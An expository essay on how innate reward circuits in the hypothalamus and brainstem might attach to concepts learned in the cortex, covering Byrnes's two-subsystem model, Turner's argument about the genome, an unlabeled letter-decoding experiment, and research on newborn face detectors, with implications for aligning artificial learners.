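# How Innate Reward Circuits Attach to Learned Concepts, and Whether the Mechanism Carries Over to Artificial Networks

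## Innate reward circuits and concepts learned in a lifetime

Innate reward circuits are groups of neurons, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that produce pleasant or unpleasant signals without prior learning. In a newborn, sugar on the tongue activates some of them and a pinprick activates others. Most things that people and other animals come to care about have no such simple trigger. Suppose a calm voice on the telephone tells a woman that her friend Anna has broken a leg. She feels bad at once, although she sees no injury and hears no cry. The same sounds would not affect a listener who spoke no English. The woman learned the words as a child and learned who Anna is as an adult. No innate circuit can decode the sentence, but her bad feeling comes at least partly from innate circuits, so something in her brain must connect a learned thought to an innate reaction.

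### The brain regions involved

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and reproduction. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and swallowing, sets the level of arousal, and has simple sensory processors of its own. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, holds most of what a person knows, from faces to grammar. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives input from most of it, and helps an animal select actions and learn from reward. The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe, links sights and sounds with things such as pain, danger and food.

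Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides these regions into two subsystems. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), part of a series of posts on brain-like AI, he argues that the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement) all "learn from scratch", meaning that their early output is no more useful to the animal than chance and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. By his figures, the cortex and striatum, defined broadly to include the amygdala, make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures form what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which has genetically specified circuits and works from birth.

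Genes and experience shape both the cortex and the innate circuits. Genes supply the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates. The closest comparison is an untrained artificial neural network, whose architecture an engineer has chosen but whose weights are still random. As examples of innate circuits that change with experience, Byrnes cites one in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins, and one in the rat that increases the appetite for salt after repeated salt deprivation. Each works like a counter in a program, adjusting one quantity in a way the genes specify, without building up knowledge of the world.

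Hunger is the clearest example of what such circuits do. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the next post in the series, Byrnes describes a population of hypothalamic neurons that responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, making food rewarding, reducing fertility and growth, and dulling pain. Other innate circuits act without involving the learning regions. For example, a dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field activates a brainstem detector that connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse could seldom learn this response by trial and error, because its first mistake would usually kill it.

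Cell biology provides some independent support for the division between learning and steering. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) draw on recent atlases that classify the cells of the whole mouse brain by the genes they express. They point out that the greatest variety of neurons lies in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons but largely repeat the same cell types. They use the division to explain this pattern, arguing that a general learning system can grow by copying a module, whereas swallowing, thirst and itch each need special hardware. The atlases show where the genome specifies the most kinds of cell, but they don't establish that the cortex starts life without useful content, since two cells of the same type can have quite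 different connections.

Evidence from newborns bears on that more directly but is harder to interpret. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But newborns have already had months to learn in the womb, and researchers still dispute whether some famous newborn abilities, such as copying an adult who sticks out his tongue, exist at all. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold instead that the cortex contains specialised innate modules. Byrnes says he is unsure how many neuroscientists would accept his hypothesis, because few have posed the question in this form.

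Byrnes, Chen and Macosko all reject the old "lizard brain" theory that a primitive core sits under a rational outer layer, though this account may remind readers of it. The earliest vertebrates already had both a learning part and a steering part, and on this account the drives behind compassion, curiosity and friendship belong to the steering part along with hunger.

### Primary reward, learned value and the world model

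A *primary reward* is a positive or negative signal that an innate circuit issues without prior learning, as for sweet taste or pain. *Learned value* is an estimate, built up from experience, of how much primary reward a situation will lead to. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, ties the two together with a simple rule. Let $V(s)$ be the learned value of situation $s$, let $r$ be the reward that arrives on leaving it, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. The learner computes a prediction error

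$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and then changes $V(s)$ by $\alpha\delta$. Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets sugar worth 1 unit, with nothing afterwards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of the tone rises from 0 to 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three. Over more trials, the value approaches 1 and the error shrinks towards zero. The rat now responds positively to a sound that its genes did not specify. If a light regularly comes before the tone, the light gains value too, because the rule includes $V(s')$ as well as $r$.

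Brains appear to do something close to this. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when a reward comes unexpectedly and less when an expected one fails to come, which is how $\delta$ behaves. The paper also lists ways in which an animal's reward differs from the score in a game. An animal's reward has many components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care and affection, and the mixture changes over a lifetime. Many of these components depend on need, so water stops rewarding a thirsty person once she has drunk enough.

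The choice of primary reward determines what a learner becomes good at. Chen and Macosko compare the steering regions to the part of the chess program AlphaZero that returns +1 for a win and –1 for a loss. The rest of the program's play developed from that signal. Byrnes makes the same point with squirrels, whose cortex may run learning algorithms similar to those in the human cortex. On his account, squirrels come to bury nuts because their brainstem rewards it.

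The *world model* is the body of learned concepts and expectations that an animal uses to predict its surroundings. Most of it is held in the cortex, and it grows mainly through prediction. The cortex finds patterns in sensory input, then patterns among those patterns, and corrects itself when its predictions are wrong. Reward influences what an animal attends to, and so what it learns about, but does not determine what it concludes. Byrnes stresses this in a discussion with readers of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his essay on how social drives might work. A person who knows that a friend is unhappy cannot simply decide to think that the friend is happy, even if that would feel better. Similarly, the woman on the telephone can turn her mind to something else, but she cannot easily un-know that Anna has broken a leg.

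### The grounding problem

Learned value may well explain some of her reaction. Perhaps Anna drives her to work, and bad news about Anna has often been followed by inconvenience. The update rule would then give such news a negative value without any special machinery. But learned value seems unlikely to explain the whole reaction, because people also feel bad for friends from whom they expect nothing.

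In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes makes a parallel argument about admiration. He says he would be far more pleased to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do much more for his career. He adds that children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. These are everyday observations, and he offers no experiments to support them. If they are right, the brain must have a primary reward for being liked, and by the same reasoning, it plausibly has one for a friend's misfortune.

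That only moves the difficulty, because a reward circuit needs an input to switch it on, and here the input has to be a thought. In Byrnes's example, an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks he is stupid. A particular pattern of firing in his cortex represents Rita, the remark and the implication. That pattern ought to activate an innate circuit concerned with being liked, and the question is how the signal reaches that circuit.

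Genes cannot wire those neurons to the circuit, because he learned about Rita, politics and veiled insults during his life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent them. A learning process may find the connection, but this sort of learning needs a signal that marks right and wrong answers. We would then have to explain where in the brain that signal comes from and how the brain computes it without already understanding insults.

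This is the *grounding problem*. The circuit is fixed before learning determines which activity pattern will stand for which thing. In the 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a person's whole understanding as "a large unlabeled data structure", some of whose states must still trigger the right innate reactions. The woman's cortex has one pattern for Anna's broken leg and another for the price of onions, but the hypothalamus receives both only as activity on incoming fibres, with no label for what either represents. An essay in *Asterisk* traces the problem's name to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they refer to. In Byrnes's version, the symbols are learned concepts, and they have to connect to innate reactions.

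Byrnes concedes that a critic could avoid the problem by denying that the cortex learns from scratch. This would not help much with the telephone call, because even a cortex full of innate modules would have none for Anna or for the English word "leg". It might have a module for friendship in general, but that would still leave unexplained how the module came to apply to Anna.

Birdsong shows that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song, which its genes do not encode, and then practises it thousands of times. According to Mineault and colleagues, the bird's dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a stretch of song comes out better than expected and pause when it comes out worse, while cortical areas upstream compare the song with the remembered one. The bird's task is probably easier than the woman's, however. Every young learner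 of the species acquires the same sort of memory at the same stage of life, so genes could in principle reserve a place for it, whereas people acquire friends, enemies and ways of getting hurt in no fixed order and without limit. Mineault and colleagues call it an open question how rewards that genes encode give rise to rewards that they do not.

### Why the problem matters for artificial intelligence

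An engineer who wants a machine to pursue a goal such as curing Alzheimer's disease is in much the same position as the genome. If the machine learns its own world model, the engineer cannot simply write a line of code that points to the concept of curing Alzheimer's, because the concept is unlabeled somewhere in that model and may not exist yet early in training.

In *Two paths forward*, another post in his series, Byrnes describes a way to use the brain's solution in "social-instinct AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers would work out how the innate circuits behind human compassion and moral feeling operate, remove drives such as spite, and install the rest in a machine. He does not think a kind upbringing could replace the circuits, and points out that people who raised wolves or chimpanzees in loving households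 have sometimes lost limbs to the animals. Mineault and colleagues consider a related programme, in which researchers would infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and recordings of neurons, and then give machines only the desirable ones.

Both proposals assume that the connection between innate reward and learned concept can be rebuilt in a different learner. Copying the reward alone is not enough, because a circuit that makes a friend's pain unpleasant does nothing in a machine until some signal there marks that a friend is in pain. A machine with different senses, different training and no body may also form its concepts differently. Byrnes expects any copy to be incomplete, and he warns that the resulting machine would fall outside the human range in at least some respects, so nobody could predict its behavior just by observing people. The essay in Asterisk is more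 cautious, allowing that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. It also allows that if large language models can reach general intelligence by their present route, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for understanding their safety.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what connects innate reward circuits to learned concepts. The candidates are innate detectors, which respond to simple cues such as the outline of a face; learned predictors, which use activity in the world model to anticipate an innate reaction; gates, which control when a predictor learns and when its output takes effect; hormones that tie reward to one particular individual; and some way of registering what another animal feels. An artificial learner might have counterparts to only some of these.

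## Whether genes can specify a detector for a learned concept

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes almost certainly cannot specify a circuit that fires whenever one particular concept becomes active in the world model. Such a circuit would be the simplest solution to the grounding problem. If genes could specify one for the thought that a friend is hurt, they could connect it to an unpleasant signal, and that would be enough to explain the woman's reaction to the news about Anna.

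### Turner's argument

Turner starts from the engineer's version of the grounding problem, with an AI that is meant to value trees. Nobody can write a program before training that will count the trees in its world model, and he argues that genes are no better placed with a human concept such as death. The argument has three premises:

1. The world model is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts life with random connections.
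2. A concept that forms in such a network forms at an unpredictable place and in an unpredictable code. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. An innate circuit can respond only to signals whose location the genes can rely on.

Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. Turner draws the same conclusion for thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner and about whether someone has higher status. He does not deny that genes help shape all these concepts. Engineers also shape a network by choosing its training method and data, but they cannot tell from those choices which activity in the network represents a tree.

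Signals from the senses, by contrast, travel through cells in predictable locations. Genes could connect the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, to a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Turner does not object to such circuits. He infers that genes directly specify fairly simple things, mostly the brain's learning systems and their settings in each region, and that human values and biases grow out of these.

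Turner sums up the options in what he calls a trilemma. Either evolution found a way to locate learned concepts that AI researchers could also use, or it found one they cannot copy, or genes have no direct access to most of the interesting contents of the mind. He argues that the last is probably true. He first put the chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8%, and in August 2022 he lowered this to 3%.

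Turner made the last change partly because of an argument from the 1950s about chicks. Konrad Lorenz had attributed their pecking to innate forces, and his critic Lehrman replied that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's reply is a good warning against calling a behavior innate too quickly, but it seems weak evidence for Turner's conclusion, because pecking is not a learned concept, and if every chick makes the same movements in the egg, genes can produce pecking through them.

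### How random the cortex is

The best-known evidence that the cortex is a general learner comes from rewired ferrets. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) cites Sur and Rubenstein (2005) for the suggestion that a newborn ferret's auditory cortex can learn to "see" when it receives visual input. If so, what a cortical region represents depends heavily on its input. This is evidence against innate concepts in the cortex, but it is weaker evidence that concepts form in unpredictable places. In an ordinary ferret, signals from the eye always go to the same region, so a genetically specified circuit could still rely on visual concepts forming there.

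The cortex has a regular layout because genes set its large-scale wiring and the differences in cell structure between its areas. Byrnes, whose account of the brain Turner largely shares, claims only that the cortex's local connections are random. He allows that most people's concept of death may lie in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimeter, but he doubts that it involves the same neurons. Some people, especially young children, have no concept of death.

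So the first premise needs weakening, and so does the second. Genes may be able to encode roughly where in the cortex a concept will form. That would not be enough for Turner's imagined detector, because a cubic millimeter of cortex contains many thousands of neurons, and a circuit that responded to all of them could hardly distinguish death from sleep. But a rough location could help a learning process by narrowing the search. Turner adds in a footnote that genes could lack access to values even if the cortex did not learn from scratch.

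### The argument from people born blind

Turner considers a more flexible detector. Perhaps everyone learns to see edges first, then shapes, then people, and these concepts end up in roughly the same positions relative to one another. An innate circuit could then locate the concept of a person by its distance from the edge detectors.

Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would read from the wrong place and they would lack whatever caring it normally produces. But blind people do care about others, so he concludes that the circuit either does not exist or does not explain why people care.

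This argument is weaker than it looks. A large change in the visual areas need not change where the brain represents the concept of a person, and researchers have reported responses to faces in the usual part of the cortex in people born blind. Sighted people may also come to care about others partly through a circuit that depends on vision, while blind people do so through voices and touch. The visual circuit would then still matter, even though both groups care about others. Finally, the argument applies only to circuits that read from a fixed place in the brain. Turner says a detector could work in other ways, and he gives no comparable argument against those.

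### Circuits older than the cortex

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the argument in a review posted under Turner's essay. He argued that animals had circuits for controlling the body long before they had a cortex. These circuits already regulated things like hunger and responses to danger, so evolution never had to find the concept of food in a finished world model. It connected the new learning areas to the old circuits through interoception, the sensing of the body's own state.

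On this view, the cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals, and its concepts are tied to those signals from the start. In the easiest case, hunger, an old circuit specifies what hunger is and that the animal should not stay hungry, and the cortex learns which objects and actions reduce the signal. Kulveit suggests that anyone can check the connection between concepts and bodily signals by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, since the thought alone triggers bodily fear.

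Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits, but he asked for evidence that these circuits give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. He had said earlier that he could not see how bodily signals would make it easier to specify love for one's family.

Kulveit's example shows that a thought can set off an innate reaction, which Turner did not dispute. It cannot show how the thought acquired that power, because ordinary learning would produce the same result. The proposal is still important because an innate circuit would not need to find the right concept if its own activity helped to form the concept or taught the cortex what to connect with it. The hard part is then to say which bodily signal marks the right occasions. Hunger has an obvious signal, but for Anna's broken leg, something about a friend's pain would first have to affect the woman's own body.

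Another comment under the essay proposes a similar solution called "proxy matching". Genes specify a simple circuit that responds to roughly the right things during some critical period of learning, and the learned concept that best matches this circuit gradually takes over its function. The circuit can be much cruder than the eventual concept because it only has to distinguish that concept from competing ones at an early stage. Genes can therefore influence a learned concept without specifying where it will form, using the kind of sensory detector that Turner accepts.

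### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that human values are plainly heritable. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. In its narrow form it is

$$h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P}$$

where $V_P$ is the total variance of the trait and $V_A$ is the part due to the added-up effects of individual gene variants. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. He put political values at about 40% and listed moral and religious values among the heritable traits. He also pointed out that the heritability of behavior tends to rise with age, whereas he would expect it to fall if genes only set up a simple reward system and experience did the rest.

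Turner replied to this kind of evidence that mathematical skill is presumably heritable too, yet nobody would expect an innate algebra circuit, because our ancestors had little need for algebra. Genes could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that he and Turner were making a claim about *how* genes have this effect.

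Byrnes offered a mechanism in which people with different innate reward functions come to like different things, even though no gene refers to those things. For example, he likes a certain brand of chocolate and the Charles River. Genes surely influence his sense of taste and perhaps his sense of beauty, but none refer to the chocolate or the river. He also expects heritability to rise with age, because adults have had more time than children to find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing may not have heard of it yet.

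These replies seem right about what heritability can establish. Heritability measures differences between people, so it provides little evidence about machinery that everyone shares. If everyone had an identical innate detector for thoughts of death, it would add nothing to heritability because it would cause no variation. High heritability is therefore compatible with Turner's view, and low heritability would not have confirmed it.

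Miller's better objection was that genes do not need to "read" an adult brain to produce a useful adaptation, just as they do not need to read an adult heart. They only need to start a developmental process that uses regularities in the environment and reliably produces the right result. He accused Turner of arguing from a failure of imagination, pointing out that biologists cannot trace the whole path from genes to a finger either.

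Turner narrowed his claim in reply. He agreed that evolution can select for genes whose carriers grow up to care more about their own group, but denied that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person has a certain thought. He also doubted that the many successful adaptations in nature settle the matter, and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose frogs can learn that a certain underwater current is deadly, but nothing they can see or feel reliably marks it. Evolution might then be unable to make them innately avoid it, and a biologist who studied the frogs' many other defenses might never notice that this one was missing.

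After this concession, Turner's argument now allows for an innate tendency to care about friends, as long as that tendency arises through learning. The remaining dispute is over how closely genes can direct that learning.

### Finding a concept by its relations

The third premise, that connecting an innate circuit to a concept requires knowing the concept's location, is the most open to doubt. One reader of Turner's essay suggested that genes could instead specify a concept by the conditions it has to meet. For trees, they might in effect store a few pictures and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. They could specify death as whatever follows serious illness and leaves other creatures powerless. Turner replied that such schemes might work in theory but reminded him of AI safety proposals that sound plausible until somebody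 tries them.

Pickett and colleagues tried to build a concept into an artificial network without knowing how the senses would encode it. They were inspired by a beaver that people had raised from infancy, which built a "dam" in their house out of household items without any instruction. A circuit with every connection from eye to paw fixed in advance would presumably fail if the signals from the eye arrived by another route or in a different order.

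They reduced the problem to a reading task. A network received about two million images in sequence, each standing for one letter of text from English Wikipedia, with spaces and punctuation removed. The images were handwritten letters in one version and photographs in the other, where an apple stood for *a*, an aquarium fish for *b* and a bed for *f*. They also shuffled the pixels so that the network could not use built-in knowledge of how pictures are laid out. The images had no labels showing which letters they represented. After training, the network had to detect the word *fnord*, which characters in the *Illuminatus!* novels innately fear.

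The network also has to learn which images show the same letter. If it were given this information, the task would be an ordinary substitution cipher. Appearance is a poor guide, since a handwritten *a* can look more like an *o* than a crossed *z* looks like an uncrossed one. When the images were grouped by similarity alone, the best possible matching of groups to letters was correct only 29% of the time.

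What the network has from the start is a fixed table of letter pairs. For every letter $x$, the table gives the probability $\mathrm{Bi}(y \mid x)$ that the next letter is $y$. For example, *h* follows *t* about 14% of the time. The part that learns is a small encoder with 26 outputs, one for each letter. Given image $i$, it produces a probability $e_{i,j}$ that the image shows letter $j$. The table turns this guess into a prediction about the next image:

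$$d_{i+1,y} = \sum_x e_{i,x}\,\mathrm{Bi}(y \mid x)$$

There are now two estimates of which letter the next image shows. One, $e_{i+1}$, comes from the image itself, and the other, $d_{i+1}$, comes from the image before it. Training adjusts the encoder to make them agree, by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|} \log\left(\sum_j d_{i,j}\,\frac{e_{i,j}}{\sum_k e_{k,j}}\right)$$

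where $|B|$ is the number of images in the batch. The quantity inside the logarithm is a probability. Draw a letter from the prediction $d_i$, then draw an image from the batch, favoring images that the encoder assigns to that letter. The quantity is the chance of drawing image $i$ itself. Dividing by the sum over all images rules out a lazy solution: if the encoder gave every image the same description, this chance would be only $1/|B|$ and the loss would stay high.

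Letter pairs are essential here because individual frequencies cannot distinguish *l* from *h*, which are almost equally common in English. However, *h* often follows *t* and *l* rarely does, so an encoder that confuses them will produce inconsistent estimates.

Finally, a fixed detector adds up the log probabilities that five successive images show *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d*, and responds if the total passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using the fact that half the words in the test were trigger words. That proportion is a second piece of innate knowledge, and an animal might not have anything so exact.

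| Method | Trigger word, handwriting | Trigger word, photographs | Single character, handwriting | Single character, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, no labels | 99.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% | about 23% |
| Single-letter frequencies (better of two versions) | 69.1% | 56.1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Same encoder trained with labels | – | – | 82.3% | 33.4% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

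On handwriting, the encoder did almost exactly as well as one that had received the correct answers. It did much worse on photographs, but the detector could still combine five uncertain readings into a fairly reliable judgment. The method also worked for 2,000 other trigger words, some of them random strings that never appeared in the training text. Average accuracy for these words was 99% on handwriting and 84% on photographs.

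However, most individual training runs failed. There are a huge number of wrong ways to assign images to letters, and the encoder usually settled on a wrong assignment that no small change would improve. The researchers trained 64 encoders from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. Selecting by loss is fair because the loss requires no labels, but an animal has only one cortex and can't select among 64. The researchers also tried teaching a single network the most common letters first, but this didn't work reliably.

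The experiment refutes the third premise as a general rule. The table contains nothing about what an *f* looks like, yet one particular output comes to respond to *f* because of how that letter relates to the others. A concept can therefore be identified by its relations instead of its location. Turner's case is different, though, because the encoder had one output for each of 26 known letters, and the table guided its learning from the first step. In Turner's problem, a circuit has to find one concept among an unknown number in a world model that develops largely by its own rules.

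The experiment also provides no evidence that brains contain anything like the table. Even if they did, size would be a problem. A table for 26 letters has 676 entries, but one for 30,000 words would have 900 million. At one byte each, they would take up more space than the human genome, whose three billion base pairs can hold about 750 million bytes. Genes might be able to specify a much smaller set of relations for a few important concepts, but those relations would have to be the same in the animal's world as in its ancestors'. Pickett and colleagues took both their table and their training text from Wikipedia and did not test what happens when the two differ. For a friend's distress, the relations would have to hold whatever language people spoke and whoever their friends were. The researchers do not suggest what such relations might be. They mention the human drive for social acceptance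 as a possible case, but leave open whether it is innate or develops from simpler drives such as hunger.

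## Innate detectors for faces and members of the same species

Turner accepts that genes can connect signals from the eye to a detector for a simple visual pattern. The most studied case is newborns' interest in faces. A fixed circuit could detect the crude layout of a face, but an infant has to learn the details, such as what her mother looks like and how her mother's expression changes when she is upset.

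### Conspec and Conlern

In 1991 the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that two mechanisms lie behind an adult's skill with faces. They named one Conspec, after "conspecific", meaning a member of the same species, and the other Conlern. In outline, the theory runs as follows:

1. A newborn's brain has a circuit below the cortex, Conspec, that responds to a very simple pattern: roughly three dark blobs, two above one, on a paler oval.
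2. When something like this comes into view, Conspec turns the infant's eyes and head towards it. It cannot tell one face from another, or a human face from a monkey's.
3. All this turning gives the cortex a large number of face images to learn from while it is still developing.
4. Conlern, a set of learning circuits in the cortex, picks up the features that distinguish individuals and gradually takes over.

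This would avoid the grounding problem. Conspec acts on the cortex's input, so it can work wherever in the cortex the concept of a face eventually forms. The theory explains how an infant comes to learn about faces, but an infant could turn towards a face without enjoying it, so some further signal would have to make faces rewarding.

Much of the early evidence came from experiments in which a researcher moved a head-shaped board slowly across a newborn's view. Goren and colleagues reported in 1975 that infants with a median age of nine minutes turned their eyes and heads further to follow a schematic face than to follow scrambled features or a blank. Johnson and colleagues largely replicated this result in 1991 and found that the preference faded at four to six weeks. Johnson and Morton interpreted the fading as a sign that the cortex begins to control looking at about that age. Reynolds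 and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, cite another finding that supports the theory: newborns prefer face-like patterns only in the outer part of the visual field, which feeds the subcortical pathway more strongly.

In most later studies, however, the infants were hours or days old and had already seen faces, so they could have learned the preference quickly. Chicks can be hatched in the dark, so they can be tested before they see a face. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) gave human newborns and chicks a choice between a color photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled version with the same colors and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. The 13 newborns, one to five days old, made 61% of their turns towards the face and spent 78% of their looking time on it. The 40 chicks had never seen a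 face of any kind, and the researchers covered the chicks' eyes or heads when handling them. On its second day, each chick started in the middle of a short runway with one picture at each end. Twenty-nine of the 40 went to the human face first, and the chicks spent 71% of their choosing time beside it.

Fast learning from faces cannot explain what the chicks did, but a scrambled photograph is a weak control because it doesn't look like an object. Earlier experiments, which Rosa Salva and colleagues summarize, used better controls. Chicks were as attracted to a stuffed hen's head on a rotating box as to a whole stuffed hen, and they preferred the hen to a box covered with shuffled pieces of hen's skin. They also approached a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat as readily as the hen, although polecats eat chickens. The detector therefore seems to respond to the head of almost any animal, which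 makes "Conspec" a slightly misleading name.

### Faces or top-heavy patterns

Other researchers doubt that human newborns have any face detector. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, argue that the immature visual system simply favors certain layouts. It prefers top-heavy patterns, which have more elements in the upper half than in the lower, and congruent patterns, which have more elements in the wider part of the outline. A face has both properties, with two eyes in the broad upper part and one mouth below.

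Their best evidence comes from comparing top-heavy patterns with faces directly. Newborns preferred three blobs scattered at random in the upper part of an outline to three blobs arranged like a face. They also preferred a scrambled photograph with the features crowded towards the top to a photograph of a real face. If Conspec contained a template of a face, newborns should have preferred the real face.

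The main evidence against explaining newborns' preference for upright faces by top-heaviness alone is Farroni and colleagues' 2005 finding that the preference disappears when light and dark are reversed, as in a photographic negative. The reversed faces are just as top-heavy, so the preference should have remained if top-heaviness were enough. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the failure to find a preference proves little, because reversal may simply make a pattern harder to see. They want to know whether it also weakens newborns' preferences for patterns unrelated to faces.

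The dispute looks closer to settled in chicks, which approach face-like patterns regardless of how many features lie in the upper half. *Face processing in animal models* (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024) reports that chicks too are sensitive to contrast reversal. Chicks plausibly have a detector for the layout of a face, but these results cannot show that human infants have one.

Reynolds and Roth favor an explanation that needs no template. An infant's two eyes are about as far apart as the salient features of a face she looks at, so the images in her eyes may match unusually well. A robot with two cameras and a rule for looking at well-matched patterns reproduced several newborn preferences, but not the preference for upright over inverted faces. Adding a bias towards the upper visual field might fix this. They also describe a computer model in which waves of spontaneous brain activity,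 like those during sleep in the womb, help produce a newborn's face bias. If real brains work like this, genes could give the visual system a kind of practice with faces before birth without specifying its individual connections.

The dispute makes little difference to how well the bias directs attention. Faces are probably the most common top-heavy, high-contrast things that move close to a newborn, so a crude preference for such patterns would still lead her to look mostly at faces, even if an experimenter can draw an artificial pattern that attracts her more. Precision would matter more if the same circuit also produced reward, because the infant could then become attached to the wrong things. Experience soon refines the bias, and by three months infants prefer a real face to a scrambled, top-heavy one.

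### Recordings from the midbrain

The most likely site for Conspec is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head towards things. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 605 neurons there, 216 of which responded to pictures. Three dark blobs on a bright oval produced the fastest responses, ahead of simple shapes and photographs of faces. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) reports stronger responses to line drawings with properly arranged features than to those with scattered features.

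*Short-latency preference for faces in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled for simpler differences between pictures. According to a 2023 preprint, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, they used 150 images, 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. The groups matched in contrast, size and coarseness of detail. The researchers recorded from 222 neurons in two macaques, which kept their eyes on a central point while the images appeared off to one side.

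The neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after an image appeared. By 60 milliseconds, about half distinguished between the categories, and nearly all of those preferred faces. Areas for faces and objects in the temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds. A classifier using only the neurons' firing separated faces from other images with 80% accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92% at 100, compared with 50% for guessing. After about 110 milliseconds, more neurons were selective, but their preferences were divided fairly evenly among faces, fruit and manufactured objects, possibly because signals had arrived from higher areas of the cortex.

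Yu and colleagues expected the early signal to come straight from the eye. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2024) reports that about 10% of the fibers leaving the retina go to the colliculus, and many researchers had assumed that these fibers support fast face detection. To test this, Yu and colleagues injected the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, with a drug that silences neurons. The monkeys then failed to look at 90% of targets in the affected part of their view, up from 13%. The 114 colliculus neurons in the experiment almost stopped responding, both to faces and to everything else. No known fibers run from the relay to the colliculus in primates, so the signal most likely passes through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive input from the eyes. A simple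 simulation of that area, made of edge filters, separated faces from other images with about 80% accuracy, while a simulation of the relay did much worse.

This result counts against the simplest version of Conspec, in which fibers run directly from the eye to a template in the midbrain. It also makes Byrnes's distinction between learning and steering regions less clear, since a steering region here depends on the cortex for its input. This is probably a limited problem for his account, because some cortical signals are predictable without learning. The primary visual cortex contains an orderly map of the retina, and Wiesel and Hubel reported in 1974 that its neurons respond to edges of particular orientations even in monkeys with no visual experience. Genes could plausibly connect such signals to a face detector without having to locate a learned concept. But this would mean that at least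 one part of the cortex has useful output before the animal has seen anything.

The monkeys were also adults that had been looking at faces for years, so the colliculus could have learned its preference. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, the neuroscientist Vlad Ayzenberg, who was not involved in the study, says that the same result in newborn monkeys would settle the developmental debate. The adult neurons that Le and colleagues studied don't match newborn behavior particularly well either, because they responded strongly to upside-down and contrast-reversed faces, which newborns do not favor. A direct route from the eye may still exist. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can distinguish facial expressions they are not aware of seeing, although this could reflect changes in the brain after the injury.

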